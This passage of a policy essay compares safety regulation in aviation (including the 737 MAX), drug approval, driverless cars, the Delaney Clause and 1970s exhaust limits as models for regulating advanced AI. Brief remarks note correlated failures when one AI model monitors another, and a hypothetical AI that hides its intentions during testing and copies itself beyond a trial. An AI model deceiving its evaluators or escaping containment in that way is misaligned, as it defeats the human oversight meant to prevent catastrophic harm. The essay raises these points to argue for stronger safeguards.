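But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing may not reveal this. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times more often than engineers would calculate by assuming independence. A test lasting 100 years would probably record no joint failure. A company that uses one AI model to check another faces the same difficulty, since both models may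 miss the same errors.

A good record of past projects is not enough either. Suppose a company has used one method to write ten programs, all reliable enough, and engineers know nothing else about the method. A standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next program will be reliable enough, which is far below the confidence that the limit calls for. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers did build software this reliable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also accepts that testing before use cannot show the level of safety that aircraft software needs.

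In Butler and Finelli's view, regulators could either lower the requirement to a level that tests can show or give up on proving by experiment that it has been met. "Neither option is very appealing," they wrote. Aviation chose the second option for software.

Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from a numerical target when every other part of the system has one in the risk analysis. They suggested designing the rest of the system so that less depends on the software. Draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors did this by assuming that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times a plant needed it, so other equipment had to provide the rest of the protection. An AI developer could do the same only if something outside the model could reliably stop it.

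### The Boeing 737 MAX

An analysis can also satisfy the regulator and be wrong, as with Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft entered service in May 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight after another false reading, killing 157.

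Boeing rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. That rating permits one failure in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times the rate permitted for a catastrophic failure. It also allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor and exempted Boeing from the detailed fault analysis that a more serious rating would have required. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far but kept the rating.

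The pilots in both crashes faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A US House committee reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. The software did what its specification required, so careful programming could not have prevented the crashes.

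Airlines had 387 of the aircraft when regulators grounded them. Even if all of them had flown nonstop for the 22 months since the first entered service, they would have flown about six million hours. MCAS therefore caused at least one fatal crash per three million hours, a rate more than 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

Ord and his colleagues described this problem for colliders, where the chance that an argument is flawed can outweigh the risk calculated in it. If one analysis in 100 contained a mistake as bad as Boeing's, such mistakes would add an average risk of about three in a billion per flight hour, three times the limit for a single failure condition. Strigini's workshop slides, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), describe the expensive analyses that support claims of very rare accidents as "so often wrong."

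The FAA also let the aircraft keep flying despite its own risk estimate. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a correction the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency sent airlines instructions for pilots while Boeing revised the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

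That grounding was a conditional halt, and it ended after 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it. The crisis cost the company about $20 billion. The halt could end because investigators had found the fault and engineers knew how to correct it. Airlines also had other aircraft to fly in the meantime. A halt on large AI models would have neither advantage.

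In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction. Manufacturers should now verify that pilots will notice a warning and have time to act on it. The FAA still does not ask for the probability that pilots will miss the warning or lack the time to act.

### Whether aviation faced a looser standard

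Critics are right that early aviation could not have met the standard Russell wants for AI. If Congress had imposed today's limits in 1926, no airline could have shown it met them, and the industry would have lost the decades of flying that later made the limits achievable. Many people died in crashes during those decades, but each crash killed only the people on board and sometimes a few on the ground.

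But they are wrong if they mean that aviation still works this way. Every new type of airliner must now meet the limit before it carries passengers, and its manufacturer can't first spend a few years learning from crashes. Regulators apply the limit even to new kinds of aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to require one in a billion for electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, although these aircraft have no long accident record.

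Manufacturers may build and fly prototypes before certification because test flights supply part of the evidence for it. A test flight endangers the crew and perhaps some people below. Russell's 2023 proposal would likewise have restricted only the release of AI, but this limit offers little protection against a system that could escape control during testing.

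## Medicines and driverless cars

Aviation regulators limit the probability of each dangerous failure. Drug regulators set no such limit and instead ask whether a medicine does more good than harm to the people who will take it, given the other treatments available. People usually judge driverless cars in a similar way, by whether they crash less often than human drivers do. A product can pass either test and still kill some of the people who use it.

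### From no test to proof of safety

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that patients had been taking safely for infections as a tablet or powder. The company's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments.

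Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). Selling a deadly medicine was not illegal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because its label was false. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If the manufacturer, Massengill, had called it a "solution," the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. Inspectors traced the bottles through sales slips and doctors' records, and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

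The deaths revived a stalled bill, which became the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. It required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay by Seidman, describes two large gaps in the law. An application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA rejected it, so a company could win approval because officials were slow. Companies could also hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision.

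Both gaps mattered when the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the agency, refused to approve it despite constant pressure from the company. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that about a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which turned out to affect thousands of babies.

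Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. She had not discovered that the drug caused birth defects. If the law had required the FDA to prove that it was dangerous, American pharmacies would probably have sold it.

Some of the harm still occurred under the research exemption. The company had given about 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, and some 20,000 patients took them, including 624 reported as pregnant. Seidman counts ten deformed babies whose mothers took these tablets early in pregnancy. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links 17 such births in the United States to the drug.

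In October 1962 both houses of Congress voted unanimously to close gaps in the drug law. A company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline, and it had to file its plans with the agency before testing a drug on people. It also had to prove, with well-controlled studies, that the drug worked. Congress extended this last requirement to drugs the FDA had approved since 1938 and ordered the agency to review their effectiveness. Those drugs stayed on sale during the review.

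### What a trial can rule out

A company now tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals before asking the FDA for permission to try it on people. The FDA has 30 days to object. Trials then proceed in phases, each with more people than the last. The table applies the rule of three to the figures in the FDA's *Step 3*. Its last column shows the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, of a side effect that nobody in the trial suffered.

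| Phase | People | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on | Highest plausible rate after no cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a tolerable dose | 70% | 3% (100 people) |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Look for side effects and signs of benefit | 33% | 1% (300 people) |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Show whether the drug works | 25 to 30% | 0.1% (3,000 people) |

Multiplying the three shares shows that only 6 or 7% of the drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Most drugs fail the requirement, but companies still develop drugs because they can tell which ones have passed.

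Even the largest trial in the table can rule out only harms that affect more than about one patient in 1,000. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of recording no such death. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will die from it.

The real limit is often weaker. If half of the 3,000 volunteers receive a placebo, only 1,500 people have taken the drug, and the trial can exclude only harms more common than one in 500. Some harms also take time to appear. For long-term treatments of conditions that don't threaten life, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends that 1,500 people take the drug, but only 100 of them need to take it for a full year. If a side effect appears only after a year, it could show up only in those 100 people, and a rate of 3% could go unnoticed.

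The rule also works only if future patients resemble the volunteers. A thalidomide trial with a million participants would have revealed nothing about birth defects if it had excluded pregnant women. And the rule helps only with harms that stand out as unusual. If a drug causes a few extra heart attacks in a population where they are already common, researchers have to compare people who take it with people who don't, which can require far more participants.

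The FDA therefore accepts that some risks will appear only after approval, and no trial can be large enough to find them all. Companies must report serious side effects once a drug is on sale, and many run further studies with several thousand patients. Regulators use the rule of three at this stage too. When doctors report a side effect that never appeared in the trials, regulators base its official frequency on the size of those trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A very rare side effect can then look more common than it is, because the trials were too small to show how rare it was.

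### Why the standard is relative

Medicines strong enough to help can usually hurt somebody too. Seidman wrote that "an absolute standard of safety would prevent all drugs from being marketed." The 1938 law could have had this effect, because it required safety and did not mention benefits. George Larrick, who ran the FDA, testified in 1964 that if officials had used the dictionary definition of safety, they would have taken insulin off the market. They decided that Congress could not have meant that, and considered whether a lifesaving drug worked when judging its safety.

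That interpretation is now official policy. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that, because all drugs can have adverse effects, a company shows that a drug is safe by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. Whether they do depends on the disease and on the other treatments available. A drug that kills one patient in 100 would be unacceptable for headaches, but could be justified for a cancer that kills 30 in 100. If it prevented ten of those 30 deaths, 21 patients in 100 would die instead of 30, including the one killed by the drug.

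An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukemia. The FDA did approve thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The drug was no safer than before, but these patients had more to gain from it than people who had taken it to help them sleep.

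The amount of evidence the FDA requires also depends on the disease. It usually accepts smaller trials for drugs that treat deadly diseases, especially if patients have no good alternative, so it approves those drugs knowing less about their side effects. It tolerates less risk in preventive medicines, which healthy people take. It sometimes also counts harm to people who were never prescribed the drug. When it assesses opioid painkillers, for example, it considers people who might misuse them or take them by accident.

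This test is more forgiving than Russell's, and officials apply it with judgment. A statistician who advised the FDA told Seidman that none of the trials he examined would pass if the agency insisted on the highest standards of experimental design. Medicine is one of Russell's own examples, as critics of his target can fairly point out, but no drug company has to show, or could show, that the risk of death is as low as one in 100 million.

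### The drug lag

Proof still takes time and money. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. Its 1968 application for the anesthetic ketamine had about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes. By the mid-1970s, developing a drug cost at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s. The FDA approved about 50 innovative drugs a year in the late 1950s, but only 17 a year in the late 1960s.

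In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the 1962 law's costs and benefits to consumers. He estimated that it saved them about $100 million a year that they would have spent on ineffective drugs. He also estimated that they lost $300 million to $400 million a year because companies introduced fewer drugs and gave doctors less information about them, and another $50 million a year because weaker competition raised prices. On these figures, the law cost consumers a net $250 million to $350 million a year.

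Peltzman's estimate of the savings is open to doubt. He reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs would have fallen as doctors found out. Sales changed little in the first four years after a drug's introduction, so he concluded there had been little waste. But Seidman points out that doctors generally cannot learn much about a drug from treating patients outside a large controlled experiment. If doctors never discovered that a drug was useless, its sales would have held up, and Peltzman's method would have counted it as effective. Economists soon challenged the study, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*.

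Peltzman's treatment of safety was even more speculative. He compared the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the cost of delaying major advances. To do this, he had to guess how many disasters the law prevented and how many advances it delayed, and put a dollar value on death and disease.

William Wardell, a professor of pharmacology, took a simpler approach and compared the United States with Britain, whose rules he thought had been much more similar to America's before 1962. Over the following decade, Americans got fewer new drugs than Britons did, and got them later. This "drug lag" is better evidence that the law had an effect than a fall in American approvals alone, which could have had other causes. However, the lag was harmful only if the delayed or missing drugs were worth having.

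The critics are right that an official who wants to avoid blame will tend to ask for too much proof. Families and doctors can often tell when an approved drug has killed someone, but nobody can name most of the patients who died because a good drug arrived three years late. A regulator of AI would have the same incentive for any product whose harms were limited. But Peltzman and Wardell measured only a slowdown. Companies kept developing drugs after 1962 because they could satisfy the new law, although doing so could take 72,000 pages.

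### The 275 million miles

Driverless cars raise the question of what to do when a developer cannot satisfy even a relative standard before release. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers.

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

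This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes longer. Suppose their true death rate is 20% below the human rate. After five billion miles, the fleet would have only an even chance of proving the difference. An 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. The death rate of safer cars also takes longer to measure precisely, because there are fewer fatal crashes to count.

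Less serious harms are easier to measure because they are more common. Human drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match that rate. The hundred cars could drive that far in two months.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before sale, and that simulation and other methods might not prove it either. A law that required proof of the cars' death rate before sale would have been a de facto ban. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot projects, with regulations designed to change as evidence came in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) described both the benefit and the risk of releasing the cars early. They might improve faster on the road and save more lives overall, but a crash by a car that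 was not ready could cause a backlash that ended the industry.

California permits driverless cars in stages. A company first tests its cars with a trained driver behind the wheel, then without one, and only then offers rides to the public. By 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles with trained drivers ready to take over, and had been in 11 crashes, none fatal. Google's project became Waymo, which now runs the largest American robotaxi service.

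### What Waymo's record shows about deaths

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. They were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 180 instead of more than 1,000. They were also involved in 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, or about three instead of 58.

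These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the data behind them, and outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

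The distance is almost exactly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but it does not show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because the calculation requires a record without any deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo did not cause that crash, but the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, for human drivers as well as for Waymo. With one death on the record, the distance needed to match the 2013 rate rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

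Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough to produce a statistically significant one. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the cars eliminate speeding, drunk driving and phone use by the driver, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. But a rare fault that almost always killed people would barely show in the injury figures before it caused a fatal crash.

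The comparison is also limited to streets in cities that get little snow, and it leaves out freeways. It combines many versions of the software, so it cannot show that the newest version is as good as the average. The human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones. This is the right comparison for deciding whether the cars make today's roads safer, but sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat.

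A relative standard also needs data that companies may prefer to keep private. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its mileage. The public figures therefore might not show it if a competitor's cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers.

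### Losing the freeways

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that its cars had hit nothing. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

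The state withdrew permission for Waymo's cars to drive on freeways, where the evidence of their safety was weakest. The analysis of Waymo's 271 million miles excluded freeways for lack of data, so it could not show that the cars were safe there. Officials did not have to prove that the cars would kill somebody on a freeway, and they did not wait for a crash. They also did not have to shut down the service elsewhere, where it seemed to be preventing injuries.

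Staged permission can also stop one company without stopping its competitors. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after a human driver had knocked the person into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors gave up on the business a year later, but Waymo, a competitor, kept operating.

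### The 2026 argument over testing AI before release

In May 2026, more than 60 allies of President Trump wrote to him and urged him to have the government test and approve AI models before release. He was due to sign an order that would have increased oversight, but abruptly postponed it.

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argued against making such tests the center of regulation. Ion Stoica is a computer scientist at Berkeley, like Russell, and has co-founded several AI companies. He objects that a regulator would have to foresee every task people might give a model, every tool it might use and every setting it might work in. No test can cover a tool invented after the model has passed. He thinks the European Union's AI Act makes this mistake because it relies mainly on an assessment that developers complete before a "high-risk"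 system goes on the market.

Stoica would treat AI more like a person. Governments punish people only for what they have done, even though anyone could commit a crime. He wants independent assessors to monitor how AI systems behave in use, with stricter requirements for systems that have more autonomy and reach more people. Companies that disclose incidents and fix them quickly would get some legal protection.

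Stoica is right that tests before release will miss things, and the FDA concedes the same about drug trials. But the FDA still requires the trials, and it continues to monitor drugs after release. Stoica also accepts testing as a "baseline," so he disagrees with the president's allies mainly about how much should depend on it. His own examples support a fairly demanding baseline, since surgeons, for instance, have to qualify before they operate as well as answer for their mistakes.

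His comparison with crime works best for harms that a court can deal with afterwards. Someone who commits fraud is one person, whom the police can arrest and who has limited hours in the day, while an AI model can run as millions of copies at once.

### Small trials and irreversible harm

Drug companies carry the burden of proof before they sell anything. This requirement has not become a ban, because the standard is relative, so a drug can pass even if it harms some patients, and because trials can start small. Testing a bad drug then harms only a few dozen volunteers while producing evidence against it. Waymo's early tests worked the same way.

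Much of AI could fit this pattern. A company that sells an AI system for reading X-rays can first compare it with radiologists in one hospital. A company can release even a general chatbot to a few thousand users at first and count the cases of bad advice. Wildavsky's argument for learning by trial and error applies well to such products, because a regulator can allow trials and still limit the errors.

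A relative standard allows much less risk when the harm is extinction. The alternative to building a dangerous AI system is a world without it, and people have survived in that world for about 300,000 years. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases have recently made that world more dangerous. An AI system with a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction would still have to remove a very large amount of other risk to leave people safer, and its developer would have to show that it did.

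An AI trial may not stay small either. In phase 1 of a drug trial, researchers raise the dose gradually and stop when volunteers fall ill. AI developers could also make their systems more capable in small steps, but a system that hid its intentions, as Russell fears, might show no early signs of danger. Limiting the number of users would not contain a system that could copy itself to other computers. Inspectors in 1937 missed six gallons even though they could collect bottles from house to house.

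Volunteers in a drug trial also agree to take part. Congress made their informed consent a legal requirement in 1962, after doctors gave thalidomide to patients without having to tell them it was experimental. A test of an AI system that could cause human extinction would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused to take part.

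## Food additives and car exhaust, two legal limits that industry could not meet

Drug companies found ways to satisfy the 1962 drug law, but in two other cases Congress set limits that industry had no way to meet at the time. A 1958 law in effect set a limit of zero for any food additive that causes cancer, and manufacturers could comply only by giving up the additive. A 1970 law required carmakers to cut exhaust emissions by 90% within about five years. Carmakers said this was impossible and missed the deadline, but they eventually achieved the reduction.

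### A limit of zero

Before 1958, the FDA had to show that a food was unsafe. The Food Additives Amendment of that year instead required manufacturers to show with reasonable certainty that a new additive would do no harm, as EXTOXNET's *Food Additive Safety Laws* explains. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, secured a stricter rule for additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Under the Delaney Clause, no such additive could count as safe, however small the risk. Congress put a similar clause in its 1960 law on color additives.

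Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, told Congress that scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer, but nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. If scientists found a reliable method, he said, the government would ask Congress for authority to use it. His position was close to Russell's, since both would refuse a risk that nobody can measure. But the Delaney Clause applied only after scientists had evidence that a substance caused cancer, whereas Russell's rule would apply as soon as a developer failed to prove safety.

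The clause became stricter over the years although its wording stayed the same. In the 1950s chemists could typically detect a substance only at parts per million, and by the 1980s they could often find parts per billion. A residue that used to count as zero could become illegal once a better instrument detected it. Toxicologists were also identifying more carcinogens. They knew of four that affected people in 1958 and 37 by 1978, plus more than 500 that affected animals. These are industry figures, which the federal appeals court in Washington repeated in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The industry's list of ingredients that had caused cancer in animals included vitamins C and D.

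Researchers test for weak carcinogens by giving animals very large doses, because a small effect will usually go unnoticed at lower ones. Even if none of 50 rats develops a tumor, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. In the 1970s Canadian researchers fed rats a diet that was 5% saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and some of the males developed bladder tumors. A person would have had to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match that dose. In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market.

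Diabetics, dieters and soft-drink companies protested. In November Congress blocked the ban for 18 months and required a warning label instead. It kept extending the block until the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. Scientists later concluded that saccharin causes tumors in rats through a process that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

### The one-in-a-million exception

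By then the FDA had begun to calculate the size of cancer risks. Cooper, who saw part of this change as the agency's chief counsel, describes it as gradual in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*. Since 1962 Congress had allowed farmers to give animals carcinogenic drugs if inspectors could find no residue in the meat. In 1973, as one step in the change, the FDA proposed to treat a residue as zero if it gave a consumer less than a one in 100 million chance of cancer. Russell uses the same number, but he applies it to everybody's survival each year, while the FDA applied it to one person over a lifetime. In 1977 the FDA relaxed the figure to one in a million because it thought the stricter one would restrict drugs without doing much more for public health.

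In 1986 the FDA tried to use one in a million as a general exception to the clause when it approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. If all 240 million Americans had used both dyes at the rates the panel assumed, the red dye would have caused at most about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, and the orange dye probably none. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk."

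Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. The FDA relied on the legal principle that trivial matters can be disregarded, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial. The court noted that eating one peanut every 250 days, if each contained the permitted amount of a natural toxin, would carry a one-in-a-million risk. The judges also saw that the clause could make cosmetics more dangerous. A manufacturer that gave up a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that was toxic in some other way and had a risk of one in 10 million.

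They nevertheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance," because Congress had left no room for an exception. Legislators in 1960 had been alarmed about cancer and saw little value in dyes. They expected the agency to ask them to change the rule if it caused trouble.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost a similar argument about pesticides. From 1988 it allowed traces of carcinogenic pesticides in processed food if the risk was negligible, but in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected this for four pesticides. The ruling also threatened the use of pesticides on fresh food because, according to Congress's auditors at the GAO, a separate EPA policy meant that a pesticide that could not receive a limit for processed food also lost its limit for raw food. A spokesman for California's farmers told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that growers could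 probably replace the four but were nervous about which pesticides might be next. Osteen objected in *Pesticide Regulation Issues* that the clause prevented regulators from comparing a pesticide with its alternatives, so it could increase other risks to health or the environment.

Congress changed the rule for pesticides in 1996. Residues must now meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*. A House committee indicated that a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million would meet this standard. Regulators had wanted roughly that limit, but they got it only when Congress acted. Other food additives are still subject to the Delaney Clause.

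The clause did not always remove an additive quickly. The 1960 law let manufacturers keep selling existing dyes for two and a half years while they tested them, and allowed the FDA to extend that period. The FDA's *Provisional Listing of Certain Color Additives; Postponement of Closing Dates* (1985) was still granting extensions for nine dyes, including Red No. 3. In 1990 the FDA ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics because the dye had caused thyroid tumors in male rats, but it left the dye in food.

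After campaigners petitioned the FDA in 2022, it withdrew permission to use the dye in food and medicines taken by mouth in January 2025, giving food companies until January 2027 to comply. The FDA said that the dye causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that people do not share, but the clause made no exception for this. Companies had other red dyes to use, and Congress did not intervene, although it had done so for saccharin.

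### Ninety percent in five years

Until 1970, federal law required carmakers to control pollution only as far as existing technology allowed. They made little progress, and in 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The D.C. Circuit recounts this history in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the main court decision on the law that followed.

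Congress responded with a technology-forcing standard, a legal limit that industry cannot meet when the law passes, meant to make it develop the technology to comply. Starting with the 1975 models, a new car could emit no more than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and it had to stay within those limits for 50,000 miles. Both limits were 90% below what the law allowed in 1970. A limit of 0.4 grams per mile for nitrogen oxides was to follow in 1976.

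Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, that this "simply is not technologically possible" in the time allowed. His letter, which is in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970), conceded that some experimental engines already had very low emissions. But he said that building one moon rocket by hand was different from manufacturing millions of units to the same tolerances. According to Autocar's *When American cars swapped muscle for MPG*, Ford warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles" after January 1, 1975, and said it could not meet the deadline however much it spent. Five days after Cole's letter, the Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to none (Congressional Record, 1970).

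Congress let the head of the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if the companies had tried in good faith to meet them and could prove that the technology was not available. One senator called this a "realistic escape hatch." Five companies applied for a suspension in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, refused them all.

Ruckelshaus had results from 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had yet been driven 50,000 miles, so his staff predicted how the cars would perform with this formula:

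emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The answer depended heavily on the deterioration factor. For Ford's hydrocarbons the EPA used 0.8, which meant that a car would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for an independent opinion, used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles by the EPA's factor and pass, but 0.75 grams by the Academy's and fail. The EPA's prediction for the whole industry was based on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car with a catalyst that the company had barely tested.

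### Which mistake would be worse

In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit ordered Ruckelshaus to reconsider. The companies had to prove that they could not comply, and the judges accepted their test results as sufficient proof. To rely on a prediction instead, the EPA had to show that its method was reliable.

The judges reached this view by comparing the two possible mistakes. If the EPA granted a year's delay that the companies did not need, the air would be slightly dirtier. The Academy expected this effect to be small because the 1974 models already emitted 80% fewer hydrocarbons than cars without controls. The court thought it would be worse to refuse a delay that the companies did need, because production might stop in an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs.

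An EPA official, George Allen, had argued the opposite at the agency's hearings. He said the agency could refuse a delay and still relax the limit later if the technology was not ready. If it granted a delay, companies would rely on the delay and the agency could hardly withdraw it. The judges answered that relaxing the limit at the last minute would hurt whichever company had worked hardest to meet it. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and Ford would be left with expensive equipment that made its cars drive worse, while General Motors sold cars without it.

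The court also said that the EPA had "theoretical authority" to shut the industry down but would undoubtedly never use it. Muskie had told the Senate that Congress would step in first.

Ruckelshaus granted the year's delay in April 1973. By then three of six General Motors test cars had met the limits after 50,000 miles and two more had almost done so, according to the *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (U.S. Senate, 1973). The cars used catalytic converters, in which a metal such as platinum helps burn pollutants in the exhaust. Ruckelshaus judged that models making up two-thirds of sales would almost certainly pass. He worried more about producing about ten million converters in the first year, when a fault in the process could halt assembly lines.

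He therefore introduced them in stages. Cars for California, about a tenth of national sales, had to meet limits that required a converter. Elsewhere, temporary limits allowed about half the emissions permitted for 1974 models, and most cars could meet them without a converter. General Motors' chairman still said he was "dismayed," Time reported. But according to a senator's statement in the Congressional Record, the EPA's acting head wrote that June that it was now clearly feasible to meet the original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, which Cole had called impossible less than three years earlier.

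### How late the carmakers were

Catalytic converters and the unleaded gasoline they needed arrived with the 1975 models. General Motors built its ten millionth converter in July 1976, according to The Henry Ford's *10 Millionth Catalytic Converter Built by AC Spark Plug Division*. But the companies kept asking for more time to meet the final limits. Further postponements moved the 1975 deadline to 1978, and in 1977 Congress moved it again and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit to 1 gram. EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) gives most of the dates in the table.

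| Pollutant | Limit set in 1970, per mile | Original model year | Model year it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams | 1975 | 1981, with exceptions until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams | 1976 | 1994 |

The sources differ on two of these limits. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from the makers of pollution-control equipment, dates the carbon monoxide limit to 1983, when the last exceptions ended. EPA's *The History of Reducing Tailpipe Emissions* (1999) gives the 1994 limit for nitrogen oxides as 0.6 grams for cars with up to 100,000 miles on them. The limit for the first 50,000 miles was 0.4 grams.

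Cole was right that the industry could not comply by 1975. But his company was mass-producing the main part of the solution within five years of his letter, which is a reason to be skeptical when an industry calls a limit impossible. Carmakers knew the most about what they could achieve, and they gained from understating it. Since 1969 a court settlement had also barred them from sharing research on pollution controls, so nobody had complete information. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA's hearings on the delay helped to supply what was missing. A similar procedure for an AI safety target would produce useful evidence even if every developer failed to meet the target, because companies would have to explain in public what they had tried.

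Technology forcing does not always work this well. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the exhaust limits with the government's attempt, starting in 1969, to make carmakers install air bags. They argue that how regulators carry out such a rule strongly affects whether companies develop and adopt the technology. Regulators delayed, rewrote and at one point canceled the air bag rule, and air bags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 models.

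### What a catastrophe target lacks

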